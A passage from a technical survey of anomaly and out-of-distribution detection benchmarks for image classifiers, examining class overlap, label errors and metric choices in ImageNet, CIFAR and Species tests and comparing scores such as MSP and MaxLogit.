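If both standard deviations are 15 points, the normal images contribute a standard error of 2.1 points and the anomalies 0.07. The result for a single class is uncertain by about plus or minus 4 points, and adding more anomalies would hardly reduce this. The mean over all 1,000 classes has a standard error of less than 0.1 points, provided the errors for different classes are roughly independent.

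The 50 validation images for a class can also lack variety. Kisel and colleagues found that 34 of the 50 for "planetarium" show the same building in Buenos Aires, so a detector's result for that class depends heavily on how it scores that building. The "canoe" validation images all show kayaks, although the training images are mainly of canoes. A detector that learned to tell the two boats apart would score worse as a result.

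*Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (Škvára, Franců and colleagues, 2020) describes treating one class as normal and the rest as anomalous as the most common way to turn image datasets into anomaly tests. Anomalies then outnumber normal images, the reverse of what most users face. On CIFAR-10, this gives 54,000 anomalies and 6,000 normal images. On ImageNet-1K, the ratio is 999 to 1, so a random detector has an AUPR-Out of 99.9%.

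Precision, the share of flagged images that are anomalies, depends heavily on how common anomalies are. If a detector flags 95% of anomalies and 5% of normal images, more than 99.99% of the images it flags in the ImageNet-1K test are anomalies. If only one image in 1,000 is an anomaly, which is closer to the rate in a factory or a clinic, precision is about 2%, but AUROC is the same in both cases.

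### When the anomaly shows the normal object

Some of the 49,950 anomalies show the same kind of object that the detector was trained to accept as normal. Besides pairs such as "laptop" and "notebook", *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset* (2021) lists 42 proposed mergers of ImageNet-1K classes. They include "corn" with "ear", "cassette player" with "tape player", "breastplate" with "cuirass", and the two classes called "maillot". WordNet defines one as tights for dancers or gymnasts and the other as a woman's one-piece bathing suit.

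Wrong labels create further overlaps. An expert who checked the weasel family for Kisel and colleagues found that about 80% of the "black-footed ferret" validation images show domestic ferrets, and only one of the 50 shows a black-footed ferret. Domestic ferrets also appear in 40% of the "polecat" images. If one of these classes is normal and the other anomalous, domestic ferrets appear in both groups.

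Kisel and colleagues found 797 validation images with pixel-identical copies in the training set, always under a different class. When the training copy's class is normal, the validation copy counts as an anomaly even though the detector trained on the same image.

Parts of objects also cause overlaps, as with "car wheel" and the various classes of car. Counts from the re-annotation by Volkov and colleagues imply at least 20,800 cases in which a validation image shows an object from a class other than its label, or about 21 per class on average. They estimate that a third of the images show several classes, which is higher than most earlier estimates of 11% to about 22%. However, *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) cites a hand-labelled sample of 1,000 images that gave 30%.

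How much this changes the score depends on the split. The table assumes a detector that ranks every image correctly except the overlapping ones, which it can't distinguish from normal images.

| Split | Anomalies showing a normal object | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| "laptop" normal, 999 classes anomalous | 50 "notebook" images of 49,950 | 99.95% |
| "car wheel" normal, 999 classes anomalous | up to 500 images of cars of 49,950 | 99.5% |
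| "notebook" anomalous, 999 classes normal | 50 of 50 | about 50% |

Overlap between ImageNet classes has little effect on one-versus-rest results because it is diluted across many anomalous classes. In leave-one-class-out, the overlap is concentrated in a few runs, where even an excellent detector scores at chance. The many images that show several objects are also a problem in leave-one-class-out. A photograph labelled "computer mouse" usually shows a keyboard or a desk too, and those objects are still normal when "computer mouse" is the held-out class.

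### Ahmed and Courville's alternative

The same dilution hides a more serious weakness, which is the inability to tell similar classes apart. Suppose "beagle" is the normal class and a detector can recognise dogs but can't tell one breed from another. The other 119 breeds make up only 5,950 of the 49,950 anomalies, so if the detector is at chance on dogs and perfect on everything else, its AUROC is still 94%. With "barn spider" as the normal class, a detector that recognises spiders but can't tell them apart would score 99.7%, because there are only five other spider classes.

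In *Detecting semantic anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2019) raise a general objection to one-class splits. They argue that people who need a model of one class usually want to find subtle variations of the same object, which a set of very distinct categories doesn't test. They also find it odd to take a dataset built for telling many classes apart and drop that task.

Their alternative starts from the idea that what counts as an anomaly depends on context. A bed in a kitchen is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but a system that recognises objects should label it a bed. For object recognition, the relevant anomaly is an object of an unknown class. Their examples include a new species photographed by a naturalist and a disease missing from a diagnostic tool's list. Leave-one-class-out fits such cases, where there are many known classes, anomalies are rare, and nobody has examples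 of them in advance.

Splitting ImageNet's own classes also keeps the source of the images the same, so a detector can't succeed just by telling datasets apart. The mixture of three Gaussian curves that did so well at separating CIFAR-10 from other datasets had an average precision of 11.2% when Ahmed and Courville held out CIFAR-10 classes one at a time, compared with 10% for chance.

For ImageNet, they proposed five groups of closely related classes. They sorted the groups in the class hierarchy by size, took the largest twenty as candidates, and chose those closest to practical uses. They also rejected the beetles after looking through the images, because "leaf beetle" and "ladybug" seemed to overlap. In the spider group, for example, they trained a classifier on five of the six species, then tested it on 250 images of those species and 50 of the sixth. They repeated this with each species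 left out in turn.

They used average precision with anomalies as the positive class, on the grounds that AUROC looks too optimistic when anomalies are rare. Its chance level differs between groups, because the share of anomalies does. They compared MSP with ODIN, a score that divides the logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax and slightly alters the image to raise its top probability. For large $T$ and $K$ classes, the top probability is roughly

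$$\frac1K\left(1+\frac{\max_k z_k-\bar z}{T}\right)$$

where $\bar z$ is the average logit. The ranking then depends on how far the largest logit exceeds the average, so a tie between two similar classes no longer lowers the score much. Ahmed and Courville fixed $T$ at 1,000, since tuning it would require anomalies.

| Group | Classes | Chance | MSP | ODIN | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
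| Hound dogs | 12 | 8.3% | 23.9% | 25.9% | 85.1% |
| Cars | 10 | 10.0% | 21.5% | 22.5% | 77.2% |
| Colubrid snakes | 9 | 11.1% | 18.6% | 19.2% | 69.7% |
| Spiders | 6 | 16.7% | 21.2% | 24.2% | 68.4% |
| Fungi | 6 | 16.7% | 42.6% | 44.6% | 88.2% |

These scores are low, with MSP only 4.5 points above chance on spiders. When the held-out class was "ambulance", MSP had an average precision of 11.1% and ODIN 9.5%, so the classifiers were about as confident on ambulances as on the cars they had trained on. Both methods scored below chance on the yellow garden spider, *Argiope aurantia*.

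Ahmed and Courville also trained the classifiers to predict rotations, as in RotNet, to try to improve their features. This raised MSP's average precision on CIFAR-10 from 34.9% to 40.2%. On the ImageNet groups, the gains were between 0.1 and 1.7 points, which is within or close to the variation between training runs. They also warn that better classification does not necessarily lead to better detection. Hiding a patch near the centre of each CIFAR-10 training image raised accuracy slightly and lowered average precision from 34.9% to 34.4%, but that drop is too small to be strong evidence.

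Sampling error is still large, because there are now only 50 anomalies instead of only 50 normal images. The share of anomalies, from one in six to one in twelve, is also still set by the number of classes in the group rather than by any real use. Average precision at that ratio is a poor guide to performance when one image in 1,000 is anomalous.

Ahmed and Courville acknowledge that the background can still reveal an image's class. Photographs of ringneck snakes often show them in someone's hand, and race cars are usually on a track. Partly for this reason, they hold out every class in turn, so that the ranking of methods doesn't depend on one lucky split.

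### The case for one-class tests

The best argument for one-class tests is that some users have only one kind of normal object and no class labels. A factory may have thousands of pictures of good screws and nothing else. Leave-one-class-out results are weak evidence for this case if the detector uses a classifier trained on labels. A one-versus-rest split tests whether a method can learn a single concept from unlabelled examples, while holding the dataset constant and including a wide range of anomalies.

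The objection about distinct categories applies more to the choice of anomalies than to the one-class set-up. Liznerski and colleagues tested one bird species against 199 others, which is a one-class test with close relatives as anomalies, and it proved much harder than ImageNet-30. The same could be done with Ahmed and Courville's groups by training on one breed of hound and testing against the other eleven. On the full ImageNet-1K, reporting AUROC separately for a class's nearest relatives would reveal the beagle problem without extra experiments.

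Using anomalies to choose a detector's settings is harder to defend. Anyone who splits a labelled dataset has plenty of anomalies and may tune on them, which a user with only normal data can't do. Škvára and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 and SVHN2, a dataset of house numbers. With half the anomalies available for choosing settings, the best detector was based on a generative adversarial network, in which one network tries to produce images that another can't distinguish from real ones. With no anomalies available, the same method ranked last and Deep SVDD ranked first. A one-class result is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper explains how the settings were chosen.

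### Five hundred known classes, five hundred new ones

Holding out many ImageNet-1K classes at once takes less computation than holding out one at a time, which would require training 1,000 classifiers. For *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-18 on half of the classes and used the other 500 as outliers. The model correctly classified 78.0% of validation images from the known classes. Each test used 10,000 known and 10,000 novel images, or 20 per class, and they averaged results over five such draws.

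For comparison, they tested the same network on random noise and on scene photographs from the Places dataset, after removing 18 classes that overlap with ImageNet. They included MSP, ODIN and a single-layer Mahalanobis score. They also included OpenMax, which lowers a class's logit when an image is unusually far from the class average, and a one-class SVM, which draws a boundary around the normal features.

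| Score | AUROC on noise | AUROC on scenes | AUROC on held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 97.6% | 82.3% | 78.5% |
| ODIN | 100.0% | 90.6% | 85.2% |
| OpenMax | 85.5% | 79.2% | 74.1% |
| One-class SVM | 98.5% | 82.8% | 69.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 88.6% | 59.2% | 68.9% |

The held-out classes were the hardest outliers to detect for every method except Mahalanobis. The ranking of methods also changed with the type of outlier. The one-class SVM slightly beat MSP on noise and scenes but trailed it by almost 9 points on held-out classes, so testing only on outliers from another dataset would have favoured the method that was worse at detecting new classes.

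Roady and colleagues also tried outlier exposure, with Places scenes as the auxiliary images. MSP's AUROC rose by 8.7 points on scenes but only 1.0 on the held-out classes, which suggests that the network had mostly learned about scenes. However, the revised version of the study, *Are open set classification methods effective on large-scale datasets?* by Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2020), used indoor scenes for training and outdoor ones for testing, and found similar gains on both kinds of outlier (3.3 and 2.9 points).

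Those gains are on a different metric, the area under the open set classification curve, which counts known images that are both accepted and correctly classified, rather than all that are accepted. Even a perfect detector can score only about 0.78 with this classifier, because the classifier mislabels the rest of the known images. On the held-out classes, MSP scored 0.688 and ODIN 0.714. Roady and colleagues found that much of ODIN's advantage comes from dividing the logits by $T$, which takes almost no computation, and less from altering the image.

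A random split has about a 50% chance of separating any given pair of overlapping classes. If all 42 mergers proposed in *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset* are right, around 21 of the 500 novel classes would overlap with a known class. A detector that scores 85% on the other classes and 50% on these would lose about 1.5 points overall. That is small compared with the 6.7-point gap between ODIN and MSP, but it could change the ranking of detectors with similar scores.

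The split also mixes easy and hard cases. About 60 of the 120 dog breeds would be known and the rest novel, while other novel classes would resemble nothing in the known half. A single AUROC doesn't separate performance on the easy cases from performance on the hard ones. The five repetitions changed only the test images, so the results still depend on one division of the classes, which Ahmed and Courville advise against.

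### Anomalies that look more normal than the normal images

When the normal set has several classes and the detector gets no labels, a held-out class can score as more normal than the normal images themselves. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, studied how often this happens and proposed a way to predict it. They represent each image as a point, find its $k$ nearest neighbours among all the classes, and compute the share of neighbours with a different label:

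$$\ell_k(i)=\frac1k\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_k(i)}\mathbb I[y_j\neq y_i],\qquad L_k=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell_k(i)$$

Here $\mathcal N_k(i)$ is the set of neighbours of image $i$, $\mathbb I$ is 1 if the labels differ and 0 otherwise, and $m$ is the number of images. They call $\ell_k$ neighbourhood class leakage. It measures how much the classes mix, and has nothing to do with test data getting into the training set. Take six images placed along a line, with $k=2$:

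| Image | Position | Two nearest neighbours | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | cat, cat | 0 |
| Cat | 1 | cat, cat | 0 |
| Cat | 3 | truck, cat | 0.5 |
| Truck | 4.5 | cat, cat | 1 |
| Truck | 10 | truck, truck | 0 |
| Truck | 11 | truck, truck | 0 |

The average is $L_2=1.5/6=0.25$. With ten equally large classes scattered completely at random, it would be about 0.9.

High leakage matters because most simple detectors score an image by its distance from the normal data or by how densely normal data surrounds it. If the held-out class lies in the middle of the other nine, its images look typical, while unusual images from the normal classes look anomalous. AUROC then falls below 50%, an effect Ascárate and colleagues call inversion.

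Reversing the score would fix one such class but break others. To measure this, they hold out each of the $K$ classes in turn and sort the results into those clearly above chance, those clearly below, and those within a small margin $\epsilon$ of 50%. Direction instability is

$$\rho_{\text{dir}}=1-\frac{\max(\text{number above},\ \text{number below})}{K}$$

If four of ten classes are above chance, three below it and three near it, the value is $1-4/10=0.6$. The user can't choose the right direction in advance because they don't know which kind of anomaly will turn up.

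They tested three detectors on three datasets with ten classes each: Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and Imagenette (a subset of ImageNet). The detectors worked either on raw pixels or on the codes of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. The figures below are averages over the three detectors.

| Dataset | Representation | Leakage | Classes inverted | Classes near chance | Direction instability |
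|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | pixels | 0.24 | 3% | 7% | 0.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | VAE | 0.23 | 23% | 23% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | pixels | 0.76 | 43% | 13% | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 0.79 | 50% | 3% | 0.50 |
| Imagenette | pixels | 0.78 | 43% | 43% | 0.63 |
| Imagenette | VAE | 0.84 | 50% | 33% | 0.63 |

On CIFAR-10 with VAE codes, the classes split almost evenly between the two directions, so their average AUROC means very little. Imagenette's instability is higher, partly because classes near chance also raise the figure. With pixels, about 37% of its classes lie in the more common direction, 20% in the other and 43% near chance. The detectors mostly fail on Imagenette without being consistently wrong.

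The evidence that leakage predicts instability is weaker than it appears in the table. The six rows form a low cluster and a high one, and within the low cluster the order is wrong, since Fashion-MNIST has slightly lower leakage with VAE codes but many more inversions. Pixels and VAE codes are also weak representations for photographs. Imagenette's classes include golf balls, churches and parachutes, which modern classifiers separate easily. In the features of a strong pretrained network, most neighbours would probably share a label, leakage would be low, and the problem might disappear. Ascárate and colleagues didn't test this, although the index needs no training and would take little compute on such features.

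### A held-out class that was never held out

An AUROC below 0.5 can also result from a mistake in building the test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a case with scanned documents in which "Memo" was the outlier class. A detector that measures how a network responds when parts of it are switched off had an AUROC of 0.326. The network's training data and the data used to fit the detector both contained memos, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar, which lowered its AUROC.

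Balachandran then removed the memos, retrained the network and refitted the detector, and the AUROC rose to 0.911. With a Mahalanobis score, it rose from 0.555 to 0.937. The original detector scored between 0.818 and 0.891 on three other document classes that had been properly held out.

The mistake leaves a recognisable pattern. A simple classifier given the correct labels could separate the leaked memos from the other documents perfectly, while every detector without labels did poorly. Balachandran built a test for this pattern and tried it on 52 settings made from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 20 of which had a deliberately leaked class. The test caught 18 of the 20 leaks and raised one false alarm among the 32 clean settings, but these are not independent trials because the settings share networks and data.

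On the same 52 settings, the neighbourhood leakage index separated leaked from clean no better than chance (AUROC 0.52). The leaked classes formed distinct clusters, so their neighbours mostly had the right label. A low index therefore can't rule out this mistake.

ImageNet-1K has the same problem, because the usual downloadable classifiers were trained on all 1,000 classes. If an experimenter treats one class as anomalous without retraining the classifier, that class's images will probably have high MSP, making AUROC too low. A Mahalanobis score fitted only on the other 999 classes may instead make AUROC too high, because the network has already learned features that distinguish the anomalous class.

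## ImageNet-21K as the normal set, tested with the Species dataset

If a classifier is trained on all 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes, none of them can fairly serve as an outlier when it is tested. Models trained on ImageNet-21K have a bigger version of this problem, because its 21,841 classes include many things that researchers use as outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues addressed this in the 2022 version of *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, the paper that proposed MaxLogit. They used ImageNet-21K as the normal set and collected the Species dataset, which contains photographs of species that ImageNet-21K doesn't list, as outliers. Their detectors did only slightly better than chance, though many of these outliers arguably belong to ImageNet-21K classes.

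### Near-perfect scores on CIFAR

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, had reported that large pretrained models nearly solve a standard test. They took a Vision Transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, pretrained to classify ImageNet-21K. Training it further on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, raised the best AUROC from 85% to 96%. When they sorted 3,780 of the images by eye, they also scored about 96%. Adding one labelled image of each outlier class to the training data raised the model's score to 98.7%.

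| Pretrained model | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, a ResNet, smaller version | 87.0% | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| BiT, larger version | 91.6% | 90.1% | 83.7% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| ViT | 91.0% | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| ViT combined with a ResNet | 91.7% | 96.2% | 92.1% |
| ViT, training stopped early | 88.7% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| ViT, pretrained without labels | 89.0% | 88.8% | 81.3% |

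Hendrycks and colleagues objected that over 1,000 ImageNet-21K classes overlap with CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10's classes are broad, so every breed of dog and every kind of bird or ship counts towards that number. The model had therefore trained on labelled pictures of its supposed outliers. In their conference slides, Hendrycks and colleagues call such tests "invalid".

The table gives this objection some support. The last two models are about equally accurate on CIFAR-100, but the one pretrained with labels detects outliers better by 4.3 points with Mahalanobis and 7.5 with MSP. Labels for the overlapping classes could explain the difference, although labels may also improve a model's features in general.

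Another experiment by Fort and colleagues shows how much knowing the outlier classes can help. They used CLIP, the model trained on captioned images, without further training. Given only the CIFAR-100 class names, it had an AUROC of 69.5%. Adding the ten CIFAR-10 class names as alternatives raised this to 94.7%.

However, overlap can't be the whole explanation. The smaller BiT model was also trained on ImageNet-21K but scored 81.7%, below the earlier record of 85%. The larger BiT is slightly more accurate than the plain ViT on CIFAR-100 but 5.4 points worse at detection, so the type of network also matters.

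The CIFAR test may also be easy for reasons unrelated to pretraining. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) tested four ViTs with CIFAR-10 as the normal set. With the Mahalanobis score, their AUPR was about 99% against CIFAR-100 and 73% to 81% against outliers closer to the CIFAR-10 classes. Some of that drop could come from a different ratio of outliers to normal images, which affects AUPR.

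### 1,316 species

To get outliers that ImageNet-21K models had not trained on, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded pictures from iNaturalist, a website where people post and identify photographs of wild organisms. They took only species that were not among the ImageNet-21K classes. A program scored the quality of each picture and discarded the worst, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk flagged any remaining pictures that were poor or irrelevant. The resulting dataset, Species, has 714,379 images of 1,316 species in ten groups.

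Species are a sensible source of new classes because there are so many. More than half of the known species have no pictures on iNaturalist, so even a model trained on the entire site would encounter unfamiliar ones. iNaturalist's labels are also unusually good. In *In or Out?*, a study of outlier sets for ImageNet, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) treat the site's identifications as very reliable because experts have curated them.

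The normal images came from the validation split of ImageNet-21K-P, the cleaned version with 11,221 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues compared only two scores, MSP and MaxLogit, using three classifiers that others had already trained on ImageNet-21K-P, with no further training. The classifiers were a ResNet variant, a ViT, and an MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention.

### What thousands of classes do to MSP

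MSP and MaxLogit are closely related. Taking the logarithm of MSP gives

$$\log s_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_k z_k(x)-\log\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j(x)}$$

The first term is MaxLogit. The second depends on all the logits, so it grows as classes are added and as more of them resemble the image. If $m$ classes fit equally well and dominate the sum, the second term lowers $\log s_{\text{MSP}}$ by about $\log m$.

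Suppose there are 11,221 classes, as in ImageNet-21K-P, and every logit not mentioned in the table is 0.

| Image | Highest logits | MSP | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar object that fits one class | one of 12 | 0.94 | 12 |
| Familiar dog that fits ten similar breeds | ten of 12 | 0.10 | 12 |
| Unfamiliar object | one of 10 | 0.66 | 10 |
| Unfamiliar animal that resembles ten classes | ten of 12 | 0.10 | 12 |

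MSP is higher for the unfamiliar object in the third row than for the familiar dog, while MaxLogit orders them correctly. The number of classes also affects MSP. With the same logits but 1,000 classes instead of 11,221, the unfamiliar object's MSP would be 0.96 instead of 0.66.

MaxLogit also loses information, as the last row shows. A classifier may spread its probability over ten classes because the animal was not in its training data, and a low MSP is then correct. MaxLogit should therefore help when most of the spread comes from similar normal classes, but it can hurt when the spread is a sign of novelty.

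MaxLogit's advantage over MSP is hard to see on small datasets. On CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 90.08% for MSP and 90.22% for MaxLogit. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, MaxLogit scored 7 points higher than MSP on pictures of textures and 2 to 4 points higher on two sets of scenes. With Places365, a dataset of scenes, as the normal set, MaxLogit raised the average over five outlier sets from 76.0% to 85.8%. More than half of that gain came from one set of computer-generated blobs, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%.

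They also tried a second method to check their explanation. If some classes typically get spread-out probabilities, a detector could learn what is typical for each class and flag departures from it. For each class $k$, they averaged the softmax outputs of all validation images that the classifier assigned to $k$, which gave a template $d_k$. The anomaly score of a new image is its distance from the closest template:

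$$\min_k \text{KL}\big[\,p(y\mid x)\,\|\,d_k\,\big]$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The method did about as well as MaxLogit, which supports the explanation, but it needs extra images to build the templates.

MaxLogit has been less reliable on newer classifiers. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared it with MSP on their own outlier set. For a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, MaxLogit raised the mean AUROC from 87.2% to 92.5%. But for the 12 classifiers trained only on ImageNet-1K, it was better than MSP for one, equal for one and worse for ten.

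### Results on Species

All figures in the table except the counts are AUROCs.

| Group | Species | Images | MSP, ViT | MaxLogit, ResNet | MaxLogit, ViT | MaxLogit, Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibians | 79 | 31,411 | 41.3% | 48.3% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| Arachnids | 48 | 11,575 | 44.8% | 54.6% | 55.0% | 57.2% |
| Fish | 208 | 111,377 | 41.2% | 55.5% | 53.6% | 53.4% |
| Insects | 189 | 116,635 | 47.6% | 54.9% | 52.8% | 52.1% |
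| Mammals | 96 | 24,244 | 47.6% | 50.0% | 47.5% | 46.3% |
| Mollusks | 211 | 119,465 | 43.4% | 51.9% | 49.8% | 51.6% |
| Fungi | 202 | 163,049 | 63.9% | 76.8% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Microorganisms | 61 | 1,462 | 69.3% | 82.4% | 81.0% | 84.9% |
| Plants | 176 | 120,089 | 65.7% | 75.8% | 72.9% | 73.9% |
| Protozoa | 46 | 15,072 | 71.8% | 81.6% | 81.8% | 79.1% |
| Mean of groups | | | 53.7% | 63.2% | 61.9% | 62.5% |

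MSP averaged 54.6% with the ResNet and 54.7% with the Mixer, and MaxLogit scored about 8 points higher. The choice of network made almost no difference to either score. Hendrycks and colleagues write that MaxLogit beat MSP on every group with all three models, but their figures show two exceptions, both on mammals, where MaxLogit was 0.1 points worse with the ViT and 1.8 points worse with the Mixer.

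Detection was much worse on animals than on everything else, which the means don't show. With the ResNet, MaxLogit averaged about 53% on the six animal groups and 79% on the other four. MSP was below 50% on all six animal groups with all three networks, so the classifiers were usually more confident about an unfamiliar frog or fish than about a normal image.

One likely cause is that many ImageNet-21K classes overlap but each image has only one label, so a classifier often has to spread its probability over several reasonable answers for a normal image. It may well be more confident about a clear photograph of a single animal.

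Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that "simply scaling up Vision Transformers does not make OOD detection trivial". Their results show that a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K can be a poor detector, but they are weaker evidence about scaling because the experiment included only one size of ViT.

These results also don't show how much of Fort and colleagues' 96% came from class overlap. The Species test removed the overlap, but it also had about 112 times as many normal classes and left out both the extra training on the normal set and the Mahalanobis score, which gave Fort and colleagues their best results. Hendrycks and colleagues had tried that score with 1,000 classes and run into numerical errors. Bitterwolf and colleagues later computed it for ImageNet-1K, and together with a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K it was the best detector in their study. A cleaner test would remove the overlapping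 classes from ImageNet-21K, pretrain the same ViT again, and repeat the CIFAR comparison.

### Outliers that are all alive

Every outlier in Species is an organism, while the normal set also includes vehicles, buildings and tools. A detector that flags organisms and nothing else would therefore do fairly well, even though it knows nothing about novelty. Suppose a share $s$ of the normal images show organisms. The detector can't tell those from the outliers but ranks every other normal image correctly, so

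$$\text{AUROC}=(1-s)\cdot 1+s\cdot\tfrac12=1-\tfrac{s}{2}$$

If half of the normal images showed organisms, this would be 75%. It would exceed the table's best mean of 63.2% as long as organisms made up less than about 73% of the normal images.

MSP and MaxLogit evidently don't exploit this shortcut, but a detector trained with other iNaturalist photographs as outliers might learn it. One could check by reporting AUROC against only the normal images that show organisms.

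Species also can't be used to test whether a detector can detect an unfamiliar machine, dish or building. Its results are most relevant to ecology, where images regularly show species that a classifier has no label for. Hendrycks and colleagues provide a second version of the dataset for that purpose, with some species for training a classifier and others for testing it.

### New by name or new by meaning

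An image is an outlier only if it belongs to none of the normal classes. ImageNet-21K contains general classes, such as "animal", as well as specific ones. A photograph of a frog species that ImageNet-21K doesn't list still shows an animal, so it is normal by this definition, as is every image in the six animal groups. A classifier that confidently labels such an image "animal" is correct, but the benchmark counts its confidence as a failure to detect an outlier.

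Bitterwolf and colleagues take a similar view when ImageNet-1K is the normal set. They would not accept a Sumatran orangutan as an outlier because ImageNet-1K has an "orangutan" class, even though that class's scientific name refers only to the Bornean species. They also note that the fungi in Species largely coincide with the ImageNet-1K class "mushroom", and they found ImageNet-1K objects in 57% of a sample of Species images. ImageNet-21K includes every ImageNet-1K class but one, according to *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021), so the share of Species images that show an ImageNet-21K object should be at least about as high.

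Comparing class names can miss overlap between datasets. Bitterwolf and colleagues gave photographs of the Galápagos fur seal to a ViT trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a class called "fur seal". The model assigned 92% of the photographs to that class. Someone who searched the class list only for "Galápagos fur seal" would have concluded that the animal was not in the dataset.

MaxLogit scored about 76% on the fungi, even though their overlap with "mushroom" is one of the clearest, so overlap alone doesn't seem to explain the low scores on animals. If most of the fungi pictures do show mushrooms, part of that score comes from flagging familiar things as unfamiliar. Overlap can therefore make both low and high scores on Species misleading.

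Detecting that a specific label is missing is a different task from the one the benchmark sets, because "animal" is a correct answer for ImageNet-21K images with that label. The best defence of Species is that a detailed classifier should detect this anyway, since an ecologist with a photograph of an unlisted frog gains little from the answer "animal". The second version of Species avoids most of the difficulty with broad labels because each class is a single species, so no class includes another. Photographs can still show more than one organism, such as a beetle on a flower.

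### A normal set that few have used since

No later study appears to have used all of ImageNet-21K as the normal set for detecting new classes. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* came close a year earlier, training a ViT on ImageNet-21K but testing it only on the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes. Its "out-of-distribution" images came from ImageNet-C, which consists of artificially corrupted ImageNet pictures, so they represent covariate shifts rather than new classes.

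Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Category-Extensible Out-of-Distribution Detection via Hierarchical Context Descriptions*, also came close. Their method, CATEX, keeps CLIP unchanged and learns two text descriptions for every class, one for the class itself and one for things that resemble it but don't belong. To score an image, CATEX measures how well the image matches each class's first description, and reduces that value more the better the image matches the second. It then applies a softmax to the reduced values and takes the largest probability, as MSP does with logits. Because each class has its own pair of descriptions, one can train groups of classes separately and then combine them. Liu and colleagues extended CATEX to all of ImageNet-21K this way, but for that dataset they report only classification accuracy, 38%. Their main outlier tests use ImageNet-1K or smaller sets.

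The computing power required is probably one reason for the gap. Liu and colleagues estimate that learning descriptions for all the classes at once would take over 300 GB of GPU memory, and Hendrycks and colleagues say they didn't train ImageNet-21K models from scratch because their computing power was limited. The 62% to 63% results are therefore still the main evidence for this setting. They come from two simple scores on three classifiers from 2021, so they are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

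Researchers have used Species more often with ImageNet-1K as the normal set. *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses it this way, and Bitterwolf and colleagues list three earlier works that do the same.

### Twenty ImageNet-21K classes as outliers

ImageNet-21K more often supplies the outliers than the normal set. The 2019 version of Hendrycks and colleagues' work, which did not yet include Species, used it this way, with PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO as the normal sets. Both are collections of everyday scenes in which one image can have several labels.

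They started from a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet-1K and trained it to predict, for each class, the probability that it appears in the image. They hand-picked 20 ImageNet-21K classes as outliers, including dolphin, octopus, Venus flytrap, croissant and bamboo. None of the 20 is a class in PASCAL VOC or COCO. They also avoided the ImageNet-1K classes because the network had trained on those, following a rule that was broken in the CIFAR experiments.

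MSP is poorly suited to images with several objects, because the softmax divides the probability among them. If a person, a horse and a dog in one picture all have the same high logit, MSP can't exceed a third, but MaxLogit is as high as if only the horse had that logit.

| Score | AUROC, PASCAL VOC | AUROC, COCO | FPR95, PASCAL VOC | FPR95, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 46.3% | 41.4% | 98.6% | 95.6% |
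| Average logit | 47.9% | 55.5% | 98.2% | 94.5% |
| Local outlier factor | 68.4% | 70.2% | 84.0% | 78.4% |
| MSP | 74.2% | 70.7% | 82.3% | 81.8% |
| MaxLogit | 90.9% | 90.3% | 35.6% | 40.4% |

Hendrycks and colleagues applied two older general-purpose methods, isolation forest and local outlier factor, to the network's features. Isolation forest flags points that a few random cuts can separate from the rest, and local outlier factor flags points in sparser regions than their neighbours. MaxLogit beat both by at least 20 points of AUROC. It beat MSP by 17 to 20 points, about twice its lead on Species, and this lead clearly comes from how softmax treats several objects in an image.

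Later work still uses ImageNet-21K in this role. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) tests PASCAL VOC models on a version from which other researchers had removed all classes that overlap with PASCAL VOC or ImageNet-1K. But removing classes doesn't remove every normal object. A photograph labelled "croissant" may also show a cup or a dining table, both COCO classes, and a detector that recognises the cup will score lower as a result.

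## The common outlier test sets for ImageNet-1K classifiers

Most large-scale work treats all 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes as normal, because anyone can download a classifier trained on them. The outliers must then come from outside those classes, and how researchers choose them affects how hard the test is and which detectors do well on it.

| Test set | Contents | Basis for selection |
|---|---|---|
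| iNaturalist | 110 plant species | species names |
| SUN | 50 kinds of scene, mostly outdoors | scene names |
| Places | 50 kinds of scene, mostly outdoors | scene names |
| Textures | 47 kinds of surface pattern | the whole dataset |
| ImageNet-O | 2,000 ImageNet-22K images | a ResNet-50's confidence, then inspection by eye |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 photographs from Flickr | inspection by eye |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark | 1,000 "Easy" and 1,000 "Hard" ImageNet-21K classes | distance in WordNet |
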